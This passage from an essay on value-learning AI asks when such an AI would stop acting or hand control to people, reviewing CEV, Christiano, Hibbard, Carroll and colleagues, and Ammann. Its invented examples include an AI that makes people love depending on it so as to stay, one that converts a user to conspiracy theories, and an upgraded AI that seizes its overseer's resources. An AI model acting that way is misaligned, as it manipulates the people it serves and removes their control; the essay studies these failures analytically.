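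Here the AI holds back while people are still unwise, because they won't become wise otherwise. In the usual version of the question, the AI makes people wiser first and then perhaps stops. Yudkowsky also wants people to run their own lives because, he writes in *What I Think, If Not Why*, they are happier when they do. He adds that his most painful memories are of others acting on his behalf because they thought they knew better.

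In the discussion under XiXiDu's post, one commenter returns to Atkins's alternative, proposing that people turn themselves into superintelligences instead of creating a single AI that does everything they want. The reply is that people could do both. Adults don't usually keep their children from growing up, and people with such an AI could let their children become as smart as it is, and perhaps do the same themselves. People might then be able to do for themselves whatever the AI had been doing. That would close the capability gap as well as the guidance gap, so people would lose much less if the AI shut down.

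### Change in short steps

Another commenter in the same discussion objects that people don't want to be taken to their ideal future quickly, however good it is. He imagines an AI showing a distant, fish-like ancestor of ours a vision of us and offering it the chance to advance rapidly, and he doubts the fish would say yes. He thinks we would shut an AI down in horror if it offered to turn humankind into telepathic little green men within fifty years and assured us that this was our CEV. He would have the AI offer several options for the next five years and let people pick one, then do the same again five years later.

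This plan gives people's actual decisions a role from the start, without waiting for people to become wise. Hibbard similarly prefers an ongoing interaction between the AI and humanity, because history suggests that progress has no final state. He reads the 2004 proposal as computing a "final" collective volition in advance. That reading doesn't fit everything in the essay, since Yudkowsky expects the volition to change as people make new decisions. But Yudkowsky does write of final dynamics that the initial one might settle into, and Hibbard is right that no one knows whether any exist.

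The best answer to the commenter under CEV is that the AI would count a wish for gradual change like any other wish. Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate people in the way they would want, and to consider how much they value freedom and self-reliance. If idealised people still wanted short steps that they had chosen themselves, the AI would have to offer them. His rule about distance also makes the AI reluctant to push people towards a future they can't understand, which would count against the little green men. He himself advises humanity to "Take it sloooow" after superintelligence arrives.

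The answer depends on that wish surviving the idealisation. Idealised people might decide that their dislike of rapid change was only fear, and that a slower pace would cost too many lives. The AI would then speed up change for people who had asked it not to. Someone who thinks people have a right to set their own pace, whatever their idealised selves think, will want that right written into the AI as a separate rule. Yudkowsky would resist, because he doesn't trust programmers to choose such rules for everyone.

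The five-year plan doesn't remove the AI's influence either. The AI can steer people by choosing which options to offer, and a long series of small steps, each with people's consent, could still end with little green men, a result they might not have agreed to. The plan also has no built-in end, since the AI would have to prepare new options every five years.

### The later account on Arbital

Yudkowsky and others described CEV again in an Arbital article last updated in August 2023. The article keeps the central idea of acting on extrapolated wishes where people agree, but it has much less about how the AI's work would end.

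| | Yudkowsky in 2004 | Arbital |
|---|---|---|
| When to build it | As the first superintelligence | As a second AI, after one built for limited tasks |
| Where people's wishes diverge | Leave options open | Don't interfere |
| Direct voting | Follows when people have grown up | No mention |
| Breathing space and first aid | Yudkowsky's best guess | No mention |
| Safe shutdown | If extrapolated people want it, or if extrapolation fails | If extrapolated contributors reject the result twice |
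| Check before launch | Perhaps a Last Judge | Perhaps one person who answers "proceed" or "stop" |

The article uses pizza toppings as an example of where CEV should not interfere. If people would want different toppings, CEV should let them choose their own, but it should stop an AI from turning the world into paperclips if nearly everyone would want not to be killed that way.

The Last Judge reappears in a stricter form. The volunteer who looks at the predicted outcome may tell the programmers only whether to go ahead, because programmers who saw the outcome would be tempted to change it. One suggestion is to put the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

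The twofold rejection in the table covers the case where most people's extrapolated wishes are cruel. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes, then extrapolate the project's contributors and let them accept or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that too, the AI would shut down safely and its makers would think again. It would shut down because the project had failed, not because people had outgrown the AI.

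Arbital describes the AI's task as an "autonomous open-ended mission", which doesn't suggest a temporary arrangement. But under the article's plan the AI would still rewrite itself, so it could presumably turn into something that stops. The article also leaves out direct voting, without rejecting it. The breathing space may be missing because an earlier AI would now provide it, by carrying out some fairly simple act that removed the immediate danger. CEV would be a plan for what to do afterwards.

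The article is also much more cautious about attempting CEV. It recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a very complicated goal. It advises starting with the limited kind if human-level AI is twenty years away or less. CEV would make a good first project only if it proved simpler than it looks and people had an unusually long time to prepare.

In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky goes further, writing that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even if they had a long time to think about it. Baseline humans are people with ordinary human intelligence. If he is right, some people would have to become more intelligent before anyone built the AI, which brings him closer to Atkins. Greater intelligence alone might not make their votes a good guide to their volitions. But if they also became wiser, then by the argument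 for the switchover they would need an AI's guidance less, and their main reason to build one would be to do things they still couldn't do themselves.

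## 2012 to 2015: whether a maximising AI would run out of reasons to act

If wise people keep an AI mainly to do what they can't do themselves, it should stop once doing those things adds nothing they value. To calculate when this would happen, you need a definite goal and an AI that maximises it. CEV has neither, since Yudkowsky expected to replace its main terms and guessed that the AI would settle for a good enough result. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more exact goal in 2012.

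### A goal set by a simulated philosopher

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, took up an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Indirect normativity means giving an AI a way of finding out what is good, because its makers can't write down what is good themselves. Christiano's version goes like this:

1. Make a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. Describe a simulated setting in which this person has powerful resources and can think for centuries about what is good.
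3. Take the utility function that the person finally settles on.
4. Have the AI maximise it.

The AI does not need to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post that criticises the proposal, compares the utility function to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. A mathematician can estimate that number without counting the primes, and an AI could reason in the same way about what the simulated person would probably conclude.

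*Indirect decision theory*, an essay on Arbital, has a similar definition, on which the utility of a world is how good the writer would judge it after an idealised process of reflection. The simulated deliberation produces a utility function, *U*<sub>*D*</sub>, and the AI maximises the expected value of *U*<sub>*D*</sub>, which replaces *U*\* in the basic formula. Actual people's wisdom affects how well things go, but it doesn't change *U*<sub>*D*</sub>. The simulated person reaches the same conclusions however wise people become, just as the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$ stays the same however much mathematics people learn. If improved people disagree with the simulated person, the AI follows the simulated person.

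The AI might still hand over control or stop because the simulated, idealised person wanted it to, as with CEV's orderly shutdown. That person could produce a utility function that gives high scores only to worlds where the AI carries out people's votes, or to worlds where it shuts down after fifty years.

The AI also has to be unable to influence those conclusions. In a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, one commenter worried that a simulated person who thought about the AI might choose a goal that the AI could easily achieve. Another replied that the simulation should take no input and shouldn't run a copy of the AI inside itself.

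Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He told readers of LessWrong that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise proposal made it easier to state objections. He also thought that while a catastrophe threatens, people should put their effort into avoiding death and leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

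*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the choices made in building the simulation are really ethical choices. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But being able to go hungry also helps people feel for others, which is a reason to include it. Someone also has to decide how long the simulation runs. These choices could determine whether the AI ever stops acting, because a simulated person who hasn't needed to cook or earn a living for centuries may misjudge how much ordinary people want to manage by themselves.

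Christiano later had similar doubts. He thought simulated people whose lives were very unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions, and that an AI able to gain power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. In a later version, the AI relies on predictions about people who live in the real world under its protection. Their conclusions depend partly on how they develop, so the AI's target is no longer independent of human improvement.

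### When doing nothing is best

An AI's marginal contribution compares its best intervention with doing nothing. Let *V*<sub>*h*</sub>(*a*) be the expected utility of action *a* when people have ability *h*, and write 0 for doing nothing:

$$M_{h}=\max_{a\neq 0}V_{h}(a)-V_{h}(0)$$

If *M*<sub>*h*</sub> is negative, every intervention makes things worse and a maximising AI does nothing. If it is zero, the best intervention ties with doing nothing, so the AI may stop but doesn't have to. If it is positive, the AI acts.

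Improvement raises *V*<sub>*h*</sub>(0), since wiser people do better alone, but it can also raise *V*<sub>*h*</sub>(*a*), since they make better use of help. The AI's contribution shrinks only if improvement adds more to what people achieve alone than to what they achieve with the AI.

Suppose, for example, that *U*<sub>*D*</sub> scores the state of the world from 0 to 100. Before improvement, people reach 20 alone and 90 with the AI. After improvement, they reach 80 alone and 98 with the AI. The gain from the AI's help therefore falls from 70 to 18. Now suppose people lose *s* points when the AI does the work for them, perhaps because they would rather have done it themselves. The AI's marginal contribution is then 70 − *s* before improvement and 18 − *s* after.

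| Loss *s* | Contribution before | Contribution after | What a maximising AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 18 | Acts before and after |
| 10 | 60 | 8 | Acts before and after |
| 18 | 52 | 0 | Acts before, may stop after |
| 30 | 40 | −12 | Acts before, stops after |
| 75 | −5 | −57 | Never acts |

The AI acts before people improve and has to stop afterwards if the loss *s* is between 18 and 70. If *s* is zero, it never stops. If the loss changes as people improve, the AI stops if the loss was below 70 before the improvement and is above 18 after it.

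Once people are wise, the AI gains much less by intervening, 18 points instead of 70. But a maximiser needs only a positive gain to act. With no loss to set against the 18 points, the AI still intervenes, and it would do so even for a hundredth of a point. It might do less only if it had something better to do elsewhere.

A maximiser can also choose whether to improve people. With *s* at 30, serving unimproved people gives 60 points, serving improved people gives 68, and leaving improved people alone gives 80. So if improving people lowers the score only slightly, the AI will improve them and then stop, even without a rule requiring it to leave. With *s* at zero, serving improved people gives 98 points and serving unimproved people gives 90, so the AI will also improve them, but it will keep serving them afterwards.

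The example treats the AI's help as a single package, which makes stopping look more likely than it is. Suppose 12 of the 18 points come from preventing epidemics and 6 from everyday work, and that the whole loss of 30 comes from the everyday work. If the AI had to do both or neither, it would do neither. But if it could choose, it would stop the everyday work and keep preventing epidemics, which would bring people to 92. The AI would stop completely only if it had nothing to add on any task.

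### Reasons for the AI to carry on

Even if people became better than the AI at everything, it could still be useful because their time is limited. Suppose an improved person can write six pages of research or clean three rooms in an hour, while the AI can write one page or clean two rooms. The person has six rooms to clean and eight hours to work. Alone, they spend two hours cleaning and write 36 pages. If the AI cleans, the person can write 48. In the time each takes to clean a room, the person could write two pages but the AI only half a page, so the AI has what economists call a comparative advantage in cleaning and should do it.

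Comparative advantage shows that the AI has something to offer before costs are counted. If its electricity could have powered something worth more than the 12 pages of research gained, the AI does better to stay idle. The person may also enjoy cleaning. A simple cleaning robot would free just as much time, so the argument supports keeping a useful machine, but not necessarily a superintelligence that pursues idealised preferences. The argument for keeping the AI itself is much stronger for work that nothing simpler can do.

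Protecting wise people from disasters and rival AIs may be work of that kind, and the AI might need only to stand by, with little downside. Suppose improved people reach 80 points alone, but this figure ignores a 1% chance of a disaster that would reduce them to 0, and an AI on watch would prevent nine in ten such disasters. Keeping it on watch would then add 0.72 points on average. Withdrawal is better than shutdown if the downsides of keeping watch amount to less than that, and worse if they amount to more.

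But a maximiser might do more than watch. If it could prevent 99 in 100 of these disasters by filling the solar system with defences, it would gain about another 0.07 points, so it would build them unless they reduced its score by more than that. The AI would merely stand by only if idealised people disliked large precautions or if there were a limit on what it may do.

In the 2013 LessWrong post *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, Wei Dai argued for building an AI that would waste as little as possible of the universe's potential value. A commenter, cousin_it, said they would be happy with an AI that made people on Earth better off and left them the option of using the rest of the universe later. Dai asked how it would then stop people from using up distant resources or running private simulated hells. Another commenter answered that people would be the ones causing these problems, so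 the AI would need power over people but not over the whole universe. A third pointed out that somebody else might build an AI that didn't wait to use the rest of the universe.

cousin_it explained the wish to leave the universe untouched as something like altruism. People may not want an outside agent to optimise their lives too hard, and aliens may feel the same. Dai doubted that enough people felt this strongly enough for CEV to give up on colonising space, but he suggested a compromise in which the AI would bypass any solar system that had, or might develop, intelligent life. On his compromise, the AI would have work to do for a very long time.

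People's wishes may also grow with their abilities. Once they have cured their diseases, they may want to travel to other stars. Under Christiano's fixed target, this doesn't change *U*<sub>*D*</sub>, because the simulated person has already ranked every possible future, but it does change how many of those futures people can reach. Suppose instead that the scale has no upper limit, and that star travel, which only improved people with an AI can manage, is worth 150. The AI's contribution after improvement is then 150 − 80, or 70, the same as before they improved.

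Whether wishes grow like this depends on whether *U*<sub>*D*</sub> levels off. Dai wrote his post for only one part of his views, which he called the "unbounded utility" faction, and he was far from certain that it represented his actual values. One commenter leaned towards negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, and rejected the emphasis on wasted potential. The commenter suspected that most people care about fixing present problems and think expansion into space matters only if it affects those problems. If idealised people agree, the AI will have little to do once the problems are fixed except keep them fixed. Dai replied that an AI would need to solve the same philosophical problems to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Preventing that suffering could remain a task for as long as anyone might suffer.

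### Time to reflect, or smarter people first

Dai thought an AI that would shape the whole universe would need answers to most of philosophy, including what is valuable and which beings are conscious. Its makers could work out the answers beforehand, teach it how to do philosophy, or have it use human philosophers as a "black box" whose workings they didn't understand. He put Christiano's 2012 proposal in the last group. He objected that such an AI would need superhuman power before it could solve these problems, so nobody could test it safely, and it might cause a disaster before it had the answers.

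Dai preferred to make people smarter before anyone built an AI of this kind. Selecting embryos for intelligence, for example, raises ordinary scientific problems, which people are fairly good at solving, and a mistake would not necessarily doom everyone. Work on the AI might make it harder to do this first, by shortening the time before someone builds a dangerous AI.

Christiano replied that the AI doesn't need to know what is good. It can keep its users safe, gather resources, leave the users in control of those resources, and avoid doing anything the users would find terrible. The users can then work out what they want. He agreed there was a solid case for making people smarter, and described an AI that relies on human philosophers as more like a form of cognitive enhancement. He thought that, without time pressure, the safest course would be for unaided people to think for a very long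 time, then perhaps choose one harmless computer aid, and repeat the process.

The two plans lead to different answers about stopping. Under Christiano's plan, people's own conclusions determine what happens to the resources from the beginning, so a kind of handover takes place before anyone improves. The AI still has to protect and supply people for as long as they can't do this themselves. Dai's plan requires people to be wise before the AI starts, so in the invented example the AI would begin with a contribution of 18 points and would never have had the 70. Dai still wants wise people to build it for its power, because he thinks they would need a superintelligence to make good use of the universe.

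The AI might also take back the control it had left with people. Christiano asked Dai to imagine being the AI, with an alien superintelligence in charge that had very different values from his. Christiano thought Dai could serve the alien's values nearly as well as his own. Dai agreed that he could while he was less intelligent than the alien. But if the alien upgraded him, he might decide that his model of its values was as good as the alien itself, and that he could satisfy those values better by using the resources directly. If the model was slightly wrong, the result might be disastrous.

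Christiano answered that a smarter AI should make fewer mistakes of this kind. It could see that seizing the resources might go badly and explain this to the alien, which would rather lose a little efficiency than risk a catastrophe. It could also ask the alien about this trade-off. This is a good reply if the AI knows how uncertain its model is. But Dai's AI has become overconfident, which would lead it both to take control and to stop asking. As with the improved Lonnie, such an AI lets people decide only while it thinks they know better, unless its objective or an outside safeguard protects their control.

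Dai also worried about competition. An AI like Christiano's would give him opportunities to reflect, but he already had those. Less reflective people would use their own AIs to develop nanotechnology and more powerful AIs, and he would probably have to do the same to keep up.

How bad this would be depends on how much of a disadvantage caution is. Christiano guessed that a careless AI might have an advantage of 1% or less, which taxes and regulation could cancel out. He calculated that even without them, malicious groups that made up 10% of the world and had a 1% advantage would make up only about 11% by the time the economy had grown a thousandfold. He warned that this was unusually wild speculation.

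Dai thought 1% was much too low. A cautious owner would want an explanation of every improvement the AI proposed to make to itself, and the explanation could take more work than the improvement. Because people can copy AIs, few would choose one that was 99% as efficient as the best. Christiano proposed checking only a few of the AI's decisions at random. If the owner checks one decision in 10,000, even a check that takes 100 times as much work as the project adds only 1% to the average amount of work. But Dai pointed out that the AI would still have to do the work of predicting what its owner would say about each decision, in case of a check.

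Neither had evidence about how large the gap would be. If Dai is right, people may not have time to become wise before they have to use powerful AIs, and the question of what those AIs should do once people are wise may never come up.

In a later discussion, another participant suggested that an AI could protect time for thought by putting some people in a secure place with food and housing, gathering as much power as it could, and asking them after a hundred years what to do next. Dai said that other AIs would attack the place, perhaps by sending in a manipulative message. He also doubted that the people inside would wait until they knew how to use so much power safely, and asked how many would vote to go back in for another hundred years.

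Christiano thought many would be happy to, if they could improve their lives there and let the place grow into a city and then a country. They wouldn't need to have solved philosophy by then, as long as they could keep getting smarter without losing their values. On this plan, the AI wouldn't automatically shut down after the hundred years, but would keep guarding the people inside for as long as they kept asking for more time.

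### Ambitious and narrow helpers

In October 2015, Christiano distinguished two kinds of AI that learn what you want and help you get it. An ambitious value learner tries to learn everything you want, including how you would weigh your own welfare against other people's and what you would think about technologies nobody has invented. A narrow value learner tries to learn what you are doing at the moment and which things you want as a means to something else. When Fred wants the diamond, a narrow value learner finds the right box and opens it, while an ambitious one tries to work out what would make the whole future go best by Fred's standards, and the diamond may be a very small part of that.

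A narrow helper can finish because its goal is something it can complete. Once Fred has the diamond, the helper has nothing to do until he wants something else. It stops even if Fred has become no wiser and what he wanted was foolish. An ambitious helper's goal covers the whole future, so it can stop only if it can't improve any part of that future. After fetching the diamond, it might turn to Fred's health or his hatred of Steve.

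Learning idealised preferences is an ambitious form of value learning. Christiano thought the ambitious approach would be very hard, because people give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about what they want, and on many questions there may be no single thing they want. He admitted that it might be the only approach that solves the problem people ultimately care about, since AIs will eventually make plans far better than any human could. But he thought the narrow approach would achieve more than it first appears to. A helper might learn that you want to stay in control of your AIs, gain resources and understand your own wishes better, and use all its ingenuity to help with these.

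The AI could also help people think. Christiano suggested that a helper could correct small errors in a person's deliberation, and that an outcome could then count as valuable if the person "would/did judge it valuable after extensive deliberation". If the AI goes by what people *would* judge, it can use a simulation, as in 2012, and actual people need never do the thinking. But an AI that goes by what they *did* judge has to wait for them to think, and their conclusions determine what it does.

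Narrow helpers may not always finish either. Gaining resources and keeping control have no natural end, so an AI that learned only these tasks could work on them forever. An AI that maximised the chance of completing even a small task might keep checking its work, because each check makes success slightly more certain. An AI with a narrow goal stops only if it treats the task as done at some point, or if the drawbacks of further effort outweigh the extra certainty.

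Helping people with their immediate aims can also do harm if those aims are mistaken. When the Alignment Forum republished Christiano's essay, one commenter imagined someone who wants to make themselves completely certain that God exists before they think any further. Today they can't do this, so they go on thinking and eventually realise it was a bad idea. A helper that gave them the ability would close a capability gap but leave a permanent guidance gap, because the person could no longer change their mind.

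Participants in the same discussion raised the difficulty that aims can go out of date. People want dollars because dollars buy things, so if the currency collapsed, they would stop wanting them. A narrow helper that had learned to collect dollars wouldn't know this by default and would need new information from its user. It could keep the user's options open in the meantime, but another participant doubted that it could tell which options were worth keeping without some idea of what the user ultimately wanted.

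## 2014 to 2026: when improving people also changes what they want

An AI that keeps people's options open until they know what they want will also influence what they come to want. Teaching, advice and years of reliable help all change people. If the AI has a tracking target, which it updates as people's preferences change, it has partly shaped the people who judge its work and whether it should stay.

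### An AI that makes people want it to stay

In this invented example, the AI can either leave people as they are and withdraw, or make them love depending on it and keep helping.

| Option | Score by people's present values | Score by their altered values |
|---|---|---|
| Leave people as they are and withdraw | 10 | 1 |
| Make people love dependence and carry on | 2 | 12 |

An AI with a fixed target scores both options by people's present values, so it withdraws. An AI with a tracking target scores each option by the values people would hold if it took that option. Withdrawing leaves their values unchanged and scores 10, while making them love dependence scores 12, so the AI changes their values and stays. The people and options are the same in both cases, so whether the AI stops depends only on which values it uses to score the options.

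Idealising people's preferences may not prevent this. If people loved dependence only because they wrongly believed they couldn't cope alone, their better-informed selves would reject it, and the 12 would fall. But the AI might change what people care about most deeply, and then their better-informed selves would share the new values. People would choose what their idealised selves would choose, which would close the guidance gap. They would have improved by the AI's own measure, and they would want the AI to stay.

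### What a fixed target misses

A fixed target removes the reward for changing the judges, but it also ignores real moral growth. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2014, Hibbard (2015) expects people to become richer, better educated and more intelligent, and their values to change as a result. He thinks they would consider it a catastrophe if AI systems then ran the world to serve their old values, and asks whether anyone today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries.

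This worry is weaker for idealised preferences than for actual ones. A fixed target based on the idealised preferences of people in 1800 would already leave out any prejudice they would have dropped once they learned the facts. This is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call alignment with informed preferences a partial solution.

That solution doesn't cover "genuine value change", where the new preferences are no better informed than the old. People come to value new things by practising an art in order to appreciate it more, or by taking up a new way of life. They may also adapt their wishes to whatever an oppressive or addictive environment offers.

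Suppose that over several generations people come to care about wild animals for the animals' own sake, because they live near them and not because they learn any new fact. An AI with a fixed target gives this concern no weight unless the original people's idealised selves already shared it. If they didn't, the AI keeps finding a guidance gap however wise people become, so it never has grounds to hand over decisions. In the dependence example, the same kind of target made the AI withdraw.

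One compromise is to count both old and new values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change. It cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that a rational choice should weigh a person's past, present and future values together. In the dependence example, give present values a weight of *w* and the values people would end up with a weight of 1 − *w*. Withdrawal scores 10 on both, and the alteration scores

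$$2w+12(1-w)=12-10w$$

The AI withdraws if *w* is more than 0.2 and alters people if it is less, so the answer now depends on a weight that someone has to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this difficulty about any such weighting. They add that the weighting treats a person as a collection of moments and ignores what makes them one person.

### Hibbard's filter

Hibbard tried to let the AI's target change as people change, without rewarding the AI for changing them. In 2001 he had proposed that AI should learn from signs of human happiness, but he later saw that such an AI might alter people to make them show more of those signs. In his later design, the AI learns a detailed model of human society and has each simulated person score possible futures from 0 to 1. Simulated people from the present explore a simulation of the future before they score it, so the AI gains nothing by altering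 the people who will live in that future.

Hibbard also wanted the AI to keep updating these values as people changed. But an AI that plans by today's values may have a reason to stop its program from replacing them. He therefore had the AI learn from the record of its own past actions. It scores each action by the values people held just before it, and filters out actions that people came to like because their values had changed.

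In simplified notation, let *V<sub>i</sub>*(*n*) be the value of everything that happened from action *i* until now, as judged by people with the values of time *n*. The filter uses the difference

$$\delta_i(n)=V_i(n)-V_i(i-1)$$

Both terms cover the same events, and only the judges differ. If δ is positive, people at time *n* like the results more than people did just before the action. Hibbard offers three possible tests, and the designer chooses one:

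- δ is zero or less at every later time.
- The sum of δ over all later times is zero or less.
- The sum is zero or less when later times get more weight, which makes the test sensitive to a rising trend.

An action that passes keeps the score people gave it beforehand, *V<sub>i</sub>*(*i* − 1), and one that fails gets 0, the lowest possible score. The AI then uses this record to predict which action will score highest next.

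In the dependence example, people score the alteration at 2 before it happens and 12 afterwards. If they keep their new values, δ is 10 from then on, so the alteration fails all three tests and scores 0. Withdrawal changes nobody's values, so it keeps its score of 10. The AI therefore withdraws, and would do so even if people scored the alteration at 100 afterwards.

But the filter can also rule out good influence. Hibbard expects an AI driven by human values to educate people and reduce poverty, and hopes this will bring their values closer together. Suppose people rate schooling 6 before they have had any and 9 afterwards. A cult could produce the same ratings, so the ratings alone aren't enough to tell the two apart. Here δ is 3, so schooling fails the strictest test. It passes the others only if people's approval falls far enough at other times to cancel the rise.

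The filter also doesn't identify which changes in human values the AI caused. Hibbard describes δ as the increase due to the action's effect on human values, but δ compares people before and after the action, not people with and without the AI. If people talk among themselves and come to value a vaccine the AI gave them, the AI loses credit as if it had manipulated them.

The filter also protects people only from actions that change their values. If they come to love dependence for some other reason, the AI scores its next action by the values they now hold. They rate its continued help at 12, and the help passes the test because their values no longer change. So although the AI isn't rewarded for making people dependent, it has no reason to stop helping once they are.

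### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues studied the choice of judge more generally. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI's actions move the world from one state to another and a single reward function scores each move. They add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's judgements. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, so someone has to specify which θ's reward function scores each action.

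In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now scores being shown them at −100. This turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If the AI scores each step by the values Bob holds then, and doing nothing is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories for *n* steps gives a total of

$$-100+100(n-1)=100(n-2)$$

This is positive from the third step on, so an AI that plans further ahead than two steps converts him.

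They prove a more general result for a simple class of cases, where people have two possible reward functions and can't go back once they change. If the changed person would give a higher average score in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change, however low the scores are at first. Suppose that the scores in the dependence example are yearly and that people judge the first year by their old values. Altering them scores 2 in the first year and 12 in each later year, while withdrawing scores 10 every year. The totals are equal after five years, so an AI that plans six years ahead will alter them.

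Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. The last column of this table applies each one to the yearly version of the dependence example, assuming that withdrawal counts as doing nothing and that people's values would stay the same without the AI.

| Objective | How it scores the AI | Main weakness | In the dependence example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment by the values held then | Rewards making people easier to please | Stays if it plans six years ahead |
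| Final reward | Everything by the values held at the end | Gives the AI a free hand to change people | Stays |
| Initial reward | Everything by the values held at the start | Locks in old values | Withdraws |
| Natural shifts | By the values people would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their values | Withdraws |
| Constrained real-time | By current values, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction | Withdraws |
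| Myopic | Only the next step, by current values | Makes the AI less capable, and it may still influence people | Withdraws |
| Privileged reward | By one set of values chosen as correct | Someone has to choose them | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Must be at least as good as inaction for every self the person could become | May permit only inaction | Withdraws |

They classify CEV under privileged reward. They see nothing wrong with this objective if the chosen values lead to good behaviour, but think such values are hard to choose in complex settings.

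Even an AI with a fixed target may change people in ways that leave them disliking the result. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He does nothing to pursue it, but an AI could motivate him. Once he became a poet, he would dislike the life, scoring it at −10 at every step. An AI that served his original ambition would make him a poet and then keep encouraging him for the rest of his life. So an AI with a fixed target may not withdraw, even when the person has come to want it to.

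Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either tend to encourage unwanted influence or are too cautious. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Stopping out of caution

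Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence only when it is clearly good. Let *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) be the expected total reward of a plan π, as scored by a person in cognitive state θ. The plan is acceptable only if

$$EU_{\theta}(\pi)\ge EU_{\theta}(\text{doing nothing})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta$$

Among the acceptable plans, the AI chooses one that it can't improve for any of a person's possible selves without making it worse for another. Doing nothing is always acceptable, and it may be the only acceptable plan when those selves disagree strongly.

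Suppose an AI could make people more generous by showing them what life is like for the poorest. By their present values, the lesson scores 9 and doing nothing scores 10, because they would rather not be troubled. By the values they would have afterwards, the lesson scores 15 and doing nothing scores 4. The AI does nothing, because present people would lose one point.

The AI does nothing because people's possible selves disagree. The people themselves have not changed, and the AI could still do them a great deal of good. From the outside, it looks like an AI that has withdrawn because people are wise, but its inaction is not evidence that an AI stops once its work is done.

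Improvement might even lead the AI to act again. If people came to want the lesson, and no reachable self still preferred ignorance, the lesson would pass the test. Such an AI could be inactive while people were unwise and start acting after they had improved, which is the opposite of what the guidance gap argument predicts.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is clearly good, people should ask whether to build the system at all. That is a sensible response to an AI that might manipulate its users. But if the AI could have prevented an epidemic, doing nothing also harms people, and under the test an objection from one possible self is enough to stop the AI from saving everyone.

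### Which changes are legitimate

To permit good influence and forbid bad influence, an AI has to tell them apart, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics may not be enough to do so. The same numbers as in Bob's case could describe influence that seems welcome. For example, a man might dread exercise until a trainer gets him started, and then love it. His scores could be the same as Bob's, but few people would call the trainer a manipulator.

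Nora Ammann makes this difference the central question in her series of posts *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* and her 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She argues that people's values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI can increasingly affect how they change. An AI should therefore neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. If its target tracks people's values as they change, it risks causing illegitimate changes, and if its target is fixed, it risks preventing legitimate ones.

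Ammann judges whether a value change is legitimate by how it comes about, not by whether the new values are good. She imagines Daniel, who finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something. He listens attentively for weeks and eventually loves it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but because she joined a cult that reveres it and uses coercion and drugs on its members. Ammann suggests that the difference is self-determination. Daniel chose the process and could have slowed it, stopped it or changed direction at any point, while the cult's methods undermined Elsa's ability to do so.

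Her third case is harder. Finley comes to love jazz after a recommendation system keeps showing them videos about it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to like jazz, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. An AI could make people love depending on it in a similar way, by becoming slightly more convenient every month. They could stop at any time, but stopping might never seem worth the trouble.

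Under Ammann's criterion, a legitimate change is one that people can halt while it is happening, so they need to be able to stop an AI before they have improved. An AI that obeyed requests to stop only from people whose improvement was complete would fail the criterion, even if they were delighted with the result. A drawback of the criterion is that it would also forbid a button that instantly and irreversibly made everyone peaceful.

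Papers from 2025 and 2026 accept the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate change but have not produced a reliable test for it. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that an AI needs to know the mechanism behind a change before it can decide whether to follow it, and predicts that users will lose trust in an AI that misses legitimate changes in their values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that people trust a better-aligned AI more and so let it shape their values more. An AI that follows legitimate changes well would therefore gain more power to cause illegitimate ones.

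*Constructive Alignment* proposes that designers govern how an AI affects people's values over time, instead of having it satisfy whatever values people have. People's values should develop coherently, rest on good information and be ones they endorse on reflection. The AI should also respect limits on manipulation and leave people more empowered.

The people who love dependence might meet the first three conditions. Their values could be coherent, they could know all the facts, and they could approve of themselves on reflection. The AI's conduct still fails the standards on manipulation and empowerment, which designers have to bring in from outside because the altered people's preferences don't supply them. This is the best of the recent answers to induced dependence, but it no longer relies on preferences alone. The paper describes preferences as changing with age, circumstances and each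 new generation, so someone would always have new changes to govern, though it need not be an AI.

### Who decides that people have improved enough

Suppose everyone agrees that the AI should withdraw once people are wise enough. Someone still has to judge when that is.

The AI could judge whether people have improved enough by comparing their choices with its extrapolation of what they would want. If the two agree on 95 questions out of 100, the other five may be people's mistakes or the AI's, and the comparison doesn't show which. If the AI always blames people and waits for complete agreement, one lasting error in its extrapolation will keep it in charge forever. It could also stop too early if its extrapolation merely copied people's present mistakes, because their choices would match it from the start and the AI would conclude that they had nothing left to learn.

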